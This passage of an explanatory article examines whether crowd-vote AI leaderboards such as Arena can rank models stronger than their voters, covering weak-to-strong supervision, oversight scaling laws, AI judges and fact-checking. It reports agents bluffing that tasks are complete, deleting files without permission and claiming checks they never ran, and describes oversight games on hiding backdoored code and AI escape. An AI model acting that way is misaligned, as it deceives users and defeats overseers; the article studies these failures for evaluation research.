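If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. A student that copied all the supervisor's mistakes would have a PGR of 0.

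The models came from the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old. On 22 language tasks, including common-sense reasoning and judging sentiment, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In reward modelling, where the student predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth.

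Reward modelling is also the task most like voting on Arena. Even a PGR of 1 wouldn't have shown that the student could recognise good answers, because the "correct" labels were human preferences.

Burns and colleagues improved some results with simple changes. On language tasks, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the chatbot answers without any preference labels, which raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

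### Have the results improved since 2023?

Recovery on chat preferences has improved for small models. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as research agents, then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents' best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

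The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR score, so they could discard any method that didn't work. Arena has no correct labels for most of its prompts.

One of the agents' methods estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each example. It then combines the supervisor's label with the strong model's judgment, giving the judgment more weight where the label is more likely to be wrong. This method reached 0.78 in the original experiment. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could have been noise. The strong model's judgments about those answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for these judgments too crudely, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first.

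A student can also look successful only because its test resembles its training data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others. In one case, the student beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on new examples from the same dataset but by only 0.5 points on a different dataset. The team's method, which discourages large changes to what the student learned before training, gave better results overall, but one student trained this way still did worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset. A model trained on Arena votes might likewise predict those votes very well but judge answers elsewhere poorly.

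Le and colleagues also reported one PGR of more than 15. That can happen when the ceiling is barely above the supervisor's score, because the formula then divides a small gain by a number close to zero. Readers therefore need the underlying scores to interpret a very high PGR.

### Could a model trained on votes correct the voters?

The Bradley–Terry calculation behind Arena's scores uses only a list of winners and losers, not the text of the answers, so it can't detect when voters reject an answer that gives the right dose of a medicine. A model trained on the same votes can read both answers and may already have learned the right dose. Whether it corrects the voters depends on what kind of mistakes they make.

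Suppose voters choose the better answer in 70% of battles. If their mistakes are random, the best way to predict their votes is always to pick the better answer. A model that learned this rule would identify the better answer every time. But if voters always choose the longer answer, and longer answers are better 70% of the time, the best way to predict their votes is to pick the longer one. A model that learned that rule would identify the better answer only 70% of the time.

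Averaging already removes random mistakes, so a leaderboard doesn't need a trained model for those. The model would help most with mistakes that many voters share but that no simple feature of the answers predicts. For example, many voters may misunderstand a tax rule. A strong model that can already apply the rule correctly may learn to give the correct answer more easily than it learns the voters' misunderstanding. Burns and colleagues found some support for this, since larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did.

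Voters' preference for length or a confident tone is much easier to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may also be better at imitating people than their students were at imitating small models, because future models train on so much human writing. Their reward-modelling students already showed signs of this. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy rose early in training, then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's mistakes. The researchers could tell when to stop training only because they had the correct labels.

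Several newer methods try to identify bad labels before the student learns from them. *Trust Functions* (2026) estimates when to trust the supervisor, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) considers whether the strong model can already answer the question. But *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that discarding doubtful labels can leave too few hard questions, so the student does badly on them. Arena would face the same trade-off, because hard prompts do the most to separate strong models but probably get the least reliable votes.

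Another approach is to give some supervisors more weight. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned to combine labels from several weak ones and usually gave the most weight to the best, without being told which it was. A leaderboard could try weighting its voters this way, but if most of them preferred polished answers, the careful voter would again look unreliable.

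Arena could test a vote-trained model on battles that experts have also judged. Suppose ordinary users agree with the experts in 64% of battles, a model trained on the users' votes agrees in 68%, and the same model trained on expert verdicts agrees in 74%. The vote-trained model would have recovered 4 of the 10 percentage points between the users and the expert-trained model, a PGR of 0.4. Arena should also report the result separately for battles in which the experts preferred the shorter answer, because a model that had only learned to favour length would do badly on them.

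### How oversight changes as models improve

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. It rates each model separately in the two roles, then compares these ratings with the model's general capability.

They expect skill at a game to follow a curve with two plateaus. A model below some minimum capability can't play at all, so small improvements don't help. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line with capability. The rating levels off again once the model plays perfectly, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. Results from a simple counting game fitted this curve fairly well.

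Something similar may happen on Arena. Knowing slightly more algebra doesn't help a voter with no mathematical training judge a proof. At the other extreme, easy prompts no longer distinguish between models that all handle them well.

Engels and colleagues then studied four more complex games and estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points more capable than the overseer:

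| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These figures are projections from straight lines fitted to the ratings. They allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance of success will both succeed only 64% of the time. The calculation uses the number of steps that gives the best result.

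Debate's 51.7% is close to the 50% a judge would get by choosing at random. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win. The table therefore doesn't show that debate is five times as good as the method in Wargames.

In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters gained no advantage over them. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the model that planted malicious code more than the model that looked for it. Stronger models were more likely to write code that worked, but they were no better at hiding the malicious code.

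Engels and colleagues measured general capability by Arena score, so using their curves to decide whether Arena's votes still track capability would be partly circular. They call the scores imperfect and suggest that some odd results among weaker models may reflect voters' preferences rather than the models' capabilities.

A 400-point gap may also mean something different now if voters see less of the difference between strong models. Only 200 points separated Claude Fable 5 from a small IBM model in September 2026, so a 400-point gap could now reflect an enormous difference between models. Comparisons between the four games are safer because all four use the same scale.

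### How many expert labels can votes replace?

A leaderboard could have experts check a small sample of votes and use the results to correct the rest. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model she evaluates, her verdicts can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many verdicts she gives.

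Suppose voters approve 80% of a model's answers in a very large sample. Experts check 500 of those answers and find the approval rate 5 percentage points too high, so the corrected figure is 75%. More votes would make the 80% more precise but not the 5-point correction, which depends on the 500 expert checks.

How much the votes help depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With unlimited votes, each expert label is worth at most

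1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used on their own. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model, which is why the limit is two.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and the judge is wrong about 10 of its answers. She is 90% accurate whichever 10 she misjudges, but the usefulness of her verdicts depends on which ones they are. At best, she rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so half of her rejections are false alarms. In that case ρ² is about 0.44, and 1,000 expert labels plus unlimited verdicts from her are as useful as 1,800 expert labels. At worst, she misjudges the model's 10 wrong answers, which means she approves everything and her verdicts are useless.

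The theorem assumes that each verdict is either right or wrong, that experts check a random sample, and that the correction gives an unbiased estimate for any model. It also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and her verdicts can save more expert checks. Dorner and colleagues say the result applies to crowd workers as well as AI judges. In their tests with AI judges on MMLU and MT-Bench, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7b.

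The theorem doesn't apply directly to Arena battles between evenly matched models. A model's "accuracy" there is the share of battles that experts would award it, which is about 50%, and voters probably agree with experts more often than that. But the formula with ρ still holds. If voters' mistakes favour neither model, ρ equals twice their agreement with the experts, minus one:

| Voters agree with experts | 1,000 expert verdicts plus unlimited votes are worth |
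|---|---|
| 51% | 1,000 expert verdicts |
| 68% (as on Search Arena) | 1,150 |
| 78% | 1,460 |
| 85% | 1,960 |

Voters would therefore have to agree with experts about 85% of the time for their votes to almost double the value of the experts' work. This figure applies only to how much votes add to a random sample of expert verdicts. Unbiased votes can still produce a correct ranking without any experts.

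### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

Dorner and colleagues also describe a judge who ranks models in exactly the wrong order. She marks their answers to a set of yes-or-no questions against her own. If every model is right whenever she is, they all get full marks on the questions she answers correctly. On the questions she gets wrong, a better model gives more correct answers, which she marks as wrong, so it scores lower overall.

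The reversal can be gradual. The table extends the example to judges of different abilities. There are 100 questions in order of difficulty, and each participant answers every question correctly up to some point and none after it. Model A gets 90 right and model B gets 80.

| Questions the judge gets right | Her score for A | Her score for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95 | 85 | +10 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | +10 |
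| 85 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| 80 | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| 70 | 80 | 90 | −10 |

A judge whose ability falls between the two models' underestimates the gap between them, and a judge weaker than both prefers the worse model. Real voters are less consistent, because they often have no answer in mind and a good explanation may change their view. The example fits best when a voter has a firm but mistaken belief and marks down the model that contradicts it.

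### When models make the same mistakes

AI judges could replace voters on questions that people can't check, but they may make the same mistakes as the models they judge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are after correcting for chance agreement. This correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions.

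Nine AI judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The pattern remained when the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. A judge from an outside company therefore doesn't guarantee a neutral result.

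Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones tend to make more similar mistakes. This could narrow the gaps on a crowd leaderboard even if voters judge as well as before. If two models are each wrong on 20% of prompts, exactly one of them is wrong in 32% of battles when their errors are unrelated, and in none when their errors overlap completely.

Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, student models gained more from a weak supervisor whose mistakes differed from their own. People probably make different mistakes from AI models, so human votes might teach a strong model things that another AI's labels couldn't. But the researchers didn't test human labels, and their results are correlations, which don't prove that the differences caused the gains.

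### Predictions that Arena could test

| Prediction | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes fail first where checking an answer is as hard as producing it. | Theory, with some support from human data | Voters agree with experts equally often on easy-to-check and hard-to-check prompts. |
| Rankings compress before they reverse. | Theory | As prompts get harder to check, clear leads turn into clear deficits with no near-ties in between. |
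| Votes fail in some subjects while they still work in others. | AI judges, with some support from human data | Agreement with experts falls by the same amount in every subject. |
| A model trained on votes copies voters' taste for length more than their factual mistakes. | AI supervisors | The model corrects both kinds of error equally often. |

The first prediction, which follows from the exception to Dorner and colleagues' theorem, is that crowd votes should be more reliable when answers are easier to check than to produce. A sudoku can take an hour to solve and a minute to check, so a person can judge a solver who is much better than she is. Checking an answer to a tax law question, however, may take as much research as writing one. Arena's results are clearer for web pages than for text, which fits this prediction, but building web pages may simply be the harder task. To separate the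 two explanations, experts would have to record how long each answer takes to check and how long it would take to write.

In the vote model with quality and appeal, the gap between two models' scores shrinks before their ranking reverses. In the earlier example, where the better model is less appealing, it leads by 87 Arena points when a, the weight of quality in votes, is 1. Its lead falls to 17 points when a is 0.6, and at 0.4 it is 17 points behind. The close scores at the top of Arena fit this prediction, but easy prompts would produce close scores too. A reversal can also happen without warning if a developer releases a new model tuned to please voters, because the model's appeal then changes all at once.

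Engels and colleagues' games support the prediction about subjects, since extra capability favoured the overseer in some games and its opponent in others. An overall ranking could easily hide a subject in which voters prefer the worse model. If the better model wins 45% of battles in one subject that accounts for a tenth of the votes, and 60% in every other subject, its overall win rate is 58.5%. Its lead is then 60 points, compared with 70 if it won 60% in every subject, and a reader who sees only the overall score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

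## How can a leaderboard measure what its voters cannot judge?

Arena introduced several measurements in 2026 that depend less on what a voter can see. Some check an answer's facts or record what an AI agent did, while one only predicts how people would have voted. The checks work best when a web page, a command's output or a running application can settle the question. AI judges that give an overall opinion have a much worse record, so a leaderboard that uses them needs experts to test them.

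### Adding fact-checks to the votes

On 14 July 2026, Arena launched a ranking for text and search that combines votes with the accuracy of the models' claims. *Factuality in the Arena*, its announcement, describes the method:

1. Arena draws a random sample of battles and extracts the individual claims from both answers.
2. It keeps only claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. The US president's age qualifies, but an opinion on how well he is doing the job does not.
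3. Search agents, which are AI models that look for evidence online, estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena corrects these estimates using a set of verified annotations.
4. Arena averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, and a larger gap counts as a stronger win.

The result for answer A is a number between 0 and 1:

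1 / (1 + e^(−(A's average − B's average) / T))

T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as the votes do.

Suppose a voter with the home-office question chooses the answer that wrongly promises her a deduction. The search agents can find the rule on the tax authority's website and record a factuality win for the other answer. Arena then searches for the scores that best fit both kinds of result, by minimising

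(1 − w) × (misfit to the votes) + w × (misfit to the factuality results)

The weight w is 25%. At 0% the ranking would use only votes, and at 100% only facts.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, Arena records a tie in the factuality comparison when those claims are true on the whole, and a loss for that answer when they are false on the whole. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts. An answer with no checkable claims therefore never loses the factuality comparison, and Arena relies on voters to reject unhelpful answers.

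Giving factuality a quarter of the weight matters a lot between closely matched models and very little between models far apart in score. If only two models are compared, the combined win rate is roughly 75% of the vote rate plus 25% of the factuality rate, provided Arena averages the fitting errors for votes and factuality separately, each over its own battles. A model with a 16-point lead wins 52.3% of votes, so it falls behind if its factuality rate is below about 43%. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of votes and stays ahead unless its factuality rate is below 8%. Arena expects the weight to keep inaccurate models out of first place, which is plausible only because the scores at the top are so close.

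### How the ranking changed

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. At least one answer made a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles. The search agents judged 87% of the text claims true, and answers to legal and government questions had the lowest accuracy.

OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level as the weight on factuality increased, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation. Voters' ratings of nearly every company's models rose over time, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more factual.

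Claude Opus 4.8 was more factual than any earlier Opus model, yet text voters rank it below the older Opus 4.6. Voters may have had good reasons to prefer Opus 4.6, but the fact-checks make it harder to treat their preference as a sign of greater accuracy.

Readers see the adjusted ranking only if they turn it on under "Corrections" in the leaderboard's filters, so anyone who copies the standard list is still getting a ranking based on voters' preferences.

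### What the fact-checks miss

Fact-checking improves on the weak judge for claims someone can look up, because a search agent has evidence and can spend longer checking. But the agents can also be wrong, and Arena's account of the method gives no error rate for them. Suppose 90% of claims are true and the agents are right about 95% of both true and false ones. They would call 86% of claims true, close to Arena's figure, and almost a third of the claims they rejected would in fact be true. Random mistakes mostly cancel out between models. But if the agents often rejected correct but obscure claims, models that answer specialist questions in detail would lose points, which would distort the ranking.

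Averaging also weights every claim equally. An answer with 19 true claims and one dangerous error about a dose scores higher than an answer with 18 true claims and two wrong dates. A developer could exploit this by training a model to pad its answers. If one of an answer's four claims is false, its average is about 75%, and adding six trivial true statements raises that to 90%. Voters might not object, since they tend to like longer answers.

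An answer can fail by leaving out an exception that applies to the user or drawing a bad conclusion from true premises, even if it makes no false claim that anyone can look up. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also explains that the ranking doesn't cover claims about the conversation itself, such as a model's statement that it ran tests.

Arena concedes that the checks are "very pedantic" and argues against giving them full weight, because most people would rather have a detailed answer that is 90% accurate than a perfectly accurate one with almost no information, except when the stakes are very high. This is a fair reason to keep the votes, but the right balance between votes and checks surely differs for a question about drug interactions and a request for dinner ideas.

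### Predicting votes before people cast them

A new model needs days to collect enough votes. Since 30 July, Arena has used AutoEval to score new models sooner, with a reward model trained on millions of past votes. Arena takes prompts and answers from real battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new model's answer. Arena uses these probabilities as artificial votes, combines them with real votes on other models, and can publish a score in under an hour. It labels the score "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

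To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rank the models released afterwards. This ranking correlated with the one from live votes at more than 0.98. When two models' live scores were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time, and when the gap was more than 15 points, it always did. The text reward model also predicted votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose AI judges such as GPT-5.

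All of these tests treat the votes as correct. If the reward model recognised a wrong dose that voters had missed, Arena would count that as the model's mistake. AutoEval makes the leaderboard faster but does not help with the weak-judge problem. It may even make the leaderboard easier to game, because a developer who could query the reward model, or build a close copy, could tune answers to it without waiting for votes.

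### Judging agents by what happens

People increasingly ask AI agents to do whole tasks, such as building a website or analysing a spreadsheet. Arena launched Agent Arena on 4 June to rank the models that run these agents, and it doesn't use battles. Each user works with one agent, and Arena collected five signals at launch:

| Signal | What Arena records | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on approve or disapprove | User |
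| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's response to a correction | User |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover from a failed one | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Computer |

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so each gets a similar mix of people and tasks. For each signal, it compares a model's average result with the result expected from a randomly chosen model. It then averages these differences across signals. Random assignment lets Arena attribute a difference in results to the model, just as it lets researchers in a medical trial attribute a difference in outcomes to the treatment.

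The agent ranking differs a good deal from the text ranking. In Arena's agent standings of 13 August, Claude Opus 5 led with an improvement of 12.2%, and Opus 4.8, which does poorly with text voters, was at 9.8%. By 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the next agent by 107 points in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), although it was tied with Opus 4.6 on text. As with web pages, harder tasks may explain part of the larger gap.

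Users who watch an agent succeed or fail have more evidence to judge by than someone who reads two essays. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that correctness influenced people's preferences most when they compared agents operating a computer. But a user can still approve a financial model with a wrong formula in it. Arena noticed that some agents left part of a task undone and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who believed the bluff would give the agent an approval.

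Signals from the computer don't depend on the user's knowledge, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Arena changed two of the five signals in the autumn. The steerability score had counted only turns after a correction, so a model that fixed nine of its ten mistakes could outscore one that made a single mistake and failed to fix it. Arena now evaluates every turn it can judge. It also replaced bash recovery, which gave no credit to a model that never failed, with the number of failures per command. An AI judge now decides which commands failed, because the old rules mistook empty searches for errors. This makes the signal more accurate, but Arena also has to check the judge. An agent could also lower its failure rate by issuing many easy commands.

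### Failures that users don't notice

The Alignment Index tests whether agents act against a user's wishes or mislead the user about their work. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena (2026) launched it on 8 October as a separate leaderboard of 27 models, based on 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even so, leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

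Session records help here because anyone who reads them can check an agent's claim that it ran a test against the commands it issued. A satisfied user has no reason to check. The index is weaker evidence about failures that leave no clear trace, such as when an agent does run a test but picks one it knows will pass. Developers might also train agents to avoid the listed failures without making them more honest in general.

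In Interaction-as-a-Judge, which Arena described on 12 November, an AI agent that can operate a computer tests an application by using it, much as a careful voter might. With this judge, the results of spending more computing power on each application (for example, by making several versions and choosing the best) improved from 55.4% to 75.5%. Arena also trained a model using only the agent's evaluations as a reward. The model gained 50 Arena points, equivalent to winning 57% of battles against the version before this training.

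The 50 points are encouraging because people preferred the result even though no votes were used in the reward. This suggests that voters and the testing agent both favor software that works. The method can evaluate and train models, but Arena hasn't replaced its web-development votes with it. Like any tester, the agent may never try the button that fails, or may not notice that the program stores passwords insecurely.

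### Can AI judges replace the voters?

A simpler remedy would be to have a strong AI model read both answers and vote, but Arena reported on 30 September that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of battles, the same model, judging with this bias, would choose them in 68%.

Comparing a model's judgments with human votes can't show which are right, because a strong model might recognise good work that people miss. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that much of models' preference for their own answers is deserved on tasks with checkable answers. The preference does harm when the judge's own answer is wrong, which is when a leaderboard most needs an independent judge. Stopping a model from judging its own answers isn't enough. *Preference Leakage* (Li and colleagues,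 2026) found that judges also favour models related to them, and that this bias is harder to detect than others.

AI judges can also struggle to rank the best systems when self-preference isn't the obvious cause. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which AI systems made teaching videos for particular learners. An AI judge scored 1,612 videos from 77 teams. Paid raters then compared pairs of videos from the ten systems it scored highest, and ten teachers, principals and professors ranked the three finalists.

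The judge was good at removing weak entries, but its order for the top ten was almost unrelated to the raters', with a correlation of −0.17. The two systems it ranked highest finished eighth and tenth. The raters' winner, which the judge had ranked fourth, was also the experts' top choice. Ten systems are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the experts never saw the seven systems that the raters had eliminated. The judge's difficulty is still easy to understand, since its average scores for all ten were between 4.47 and 4.66 out of 5.

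In Zhao, Chen and colleagues' *LitReview Arena* (2026), researchers compared drafts of literature reviews in their own areas of AI. Human drafts won 77% of decisive comparisons against AI systems, but an AI judge, Qwen3-235B, ranked them eighth of ten. The judge agreed with the experts on overall usefulness 60.6% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 86.1% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which made the judge always pick a winner and gave it half credit when the experts saw a tie.

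Two AI judges agreed about 75% of the time, so adding a second AI opinion would have made the wrong ranking look better supported. Showing the judge similar battles that experts had already decided, along with material from human drafts, raised the correlation between its ranking and the experts' from 0.467 to 0.792.

A judge can also give a steady total while its individual verdicts change between runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 ArenaHard prompts several times, with identical instructions. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. Most changes occurred where the judge had only a weak preference, and changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Such a judge may be able to rank two models but be too unreliable to decide which individual votes are mistaken or which answers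 a developer should train on.

### A case where AI comparisons worked

AI judges did much better in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which examined benchmarks that strong models had almost completely solved. The paper kept only tasks that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly. An AI judge then compared pairs of correct solutions, including the models' reasoning and tool use. The paper used earlier models of known ability as reference points to convert these comparisons into predictions of how newer models would do on harder tasks.

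Across 16 newer models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. Accuracy didn't decline as models became stronger than the reference models, which is essential for judging frontier systems. Two models can therefore both solve an easy problem and still show different levels of ability in how they solve it.

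Voters rarely see that evidence. Hiding the models' reasoning made predictions much worse in coding, cybersecurity and science, but hiding the messages a user would read made no significant difference. Comparing solutions in pairs also worked far better than marking them one at a time, which had an error of 1.01. Lin and colleagues' judge marked each video separately, so it might have ranked the top videos better by comparing them in pairs. But Zhao, Chen and colleagues' judge did compare pairs, and it failed until it had expert examples.

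When the first reasoning models appeared in early 2025, the judge badly underestimated their mathematical ability, with an average error of 6.20 compared with 0.24 for other models of that period. The method's improvement over the baseline was statistically reliable only in coding and cybersecurity. The researchers discovered these failures because the harder tasks had answer keys, and a leaderboard without them could have continued to show the wrong order.

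### Who checks the judge?

If an AI judge replaces a voter, someone still has to check that the AI is right. An expert can do this, but experts also make mistakes, and some future answers may be beyond them. A second AI can check the expert, but then someone has to check the second AI. Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem if they all miss the same errors.

The regress can stop at evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, such as whether a program passes a test, whether a forecast comes true, or where a researcher planted an error. Researchers can test the judge on cases like these before relying on it for others. This assumes that the judge will do about as well on the others, and the underestimated reasoning models show how that assumption can fail.

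Arena checks its remedies against different standards. It calibrates its search agents against verified annotations, which are a reasonable final standard for facts. It validates AutoEval against votes, so that check still relies on the same voters whose judgment is weak. The 50-point gain from Interaction-as-a-Judge is also measured in votes, though by people who could try the software themselves.

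### Calibrating the votes, step by step

A leaderboard could use a limited number of expert verdicts to find out where it can trust its votes. Arena would sort recent battles, mainly those between strong models, by domain. Experts would then judge a random sample from each domain under the same conditions as the sandwiching test.

Let q be the share of battles in which voters pick the answer that experts consider better, and v the share of votes that model A wins against model B. If voters' mistakes favour neither model, the share of battles in which A really has the better answer is

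p = (v + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

The table applies this to invented figures. In each domain, experts have judged 1,000 battles with a clear winner, enough to measure q to within about 3 points, and models A and B have 10,000 votes between them, enough to measure v to within 1 point.

| Domain | Voters agree with experts (q) | A's share of votes (v) | Corrected share (p) | Range from noise in the votes |
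|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 85% | 57% | 60% | 59–61% |
| Software questions | 70% | 54% | 60% | 57–63% |
| Medicine | 60% | 52% | 60% | 55–65% |
| Tax law | 52% | 50.4% | 60% | 35–85% |

Model A is better by the same amount in all four domains, but its lead in the votes almost disappears as voters become less able to judge. The correction restores the lead but widens the range. In tax law the range is too wide to be useful, and the true value of q might even be below 50%, in which case A's small lead would suggest that A is the worse model.

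Arena could therefore publish a corrected score only where the whole confidence interval for q lies above 55%. Medicine would pass, with an interval of 57–63%, but tax law would not, so the leaderboard could show the experts' results there or the words "not enough evidence". Arena could also test an AI judge on the same sample and use it if it agreed with the experts much more often than the voters did.

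The formula fails if voters' mistakes favour one kind of answer. Suppose voters agree with experts in 60% of medical battles overall, but in 80% when the better answer is longer and only 40% when it is shorter. The correction would then increase the advantage of models that write longer answers. Arena should break down voters' accuracy by answer length, tone and other visible features, and withhold the score if the differences are large and it can't model them reliably.

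If two experts each spent an average of 20 minutes on every battle, the four samples would take about 2,700 hours of work. The limit proved by Dorner and colleagues implies that votes can replace only some of that work. Arena would also have to repeat this work as models improve. Including some old battles each time would show whether the voters had changed or only the models. If voters' accuracy in medicine fell from 60% to 54% with the next generation of models, Arena would stop publishing a score for medicine.

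### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | How a developer could game it | Does it measure what users want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality ranking | Searching for evidence on many claims | Pad answers with easy facts, or avoid claims | Partly; accuracy matters, but so does usefulness |
| AutoEval | Training and updating the reward model | Tune answers to the reward model | As well as votes do |
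| Agent Arena | Running agents on real tasks | Flatter users, bluff, or issue easy commands | Yes, when users can tell whether the task succeeded |
| Alignment Index | Examining long session records | Avoid only the failures it looks for | Partly; users want honest agents that also do good work |
| Interaction-as-a-Judge | An agent session for each application | Make software that works only in likely tests | Mostly, for software |
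| Expert calibration | Thousands of hours of specialists' time | Identify and target the experts' tastes | Only if experts know the user's purpose |

Expert calibration is the most expensive remedy and the only one that directly measures how often voters are wrong. The cheaper checks can run every week between rounds of calibration, and they are harder to game when combined. For example, an answer padded with facts may annoy users, and an agent that wins approval by bluffing may still lose points on the Alignment Index.

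A single combined score would hide the disagreements that make these checks useful. If a model ranks first on votes and tenth on facts, a reader with a medical question needs to know both. Arena says its method supports other factuality weights, but users can't yet choose one. Letting them choose, or setting a higher weight for medicine than for recipes, would make the trade-off between votes and factual accuracy visible.
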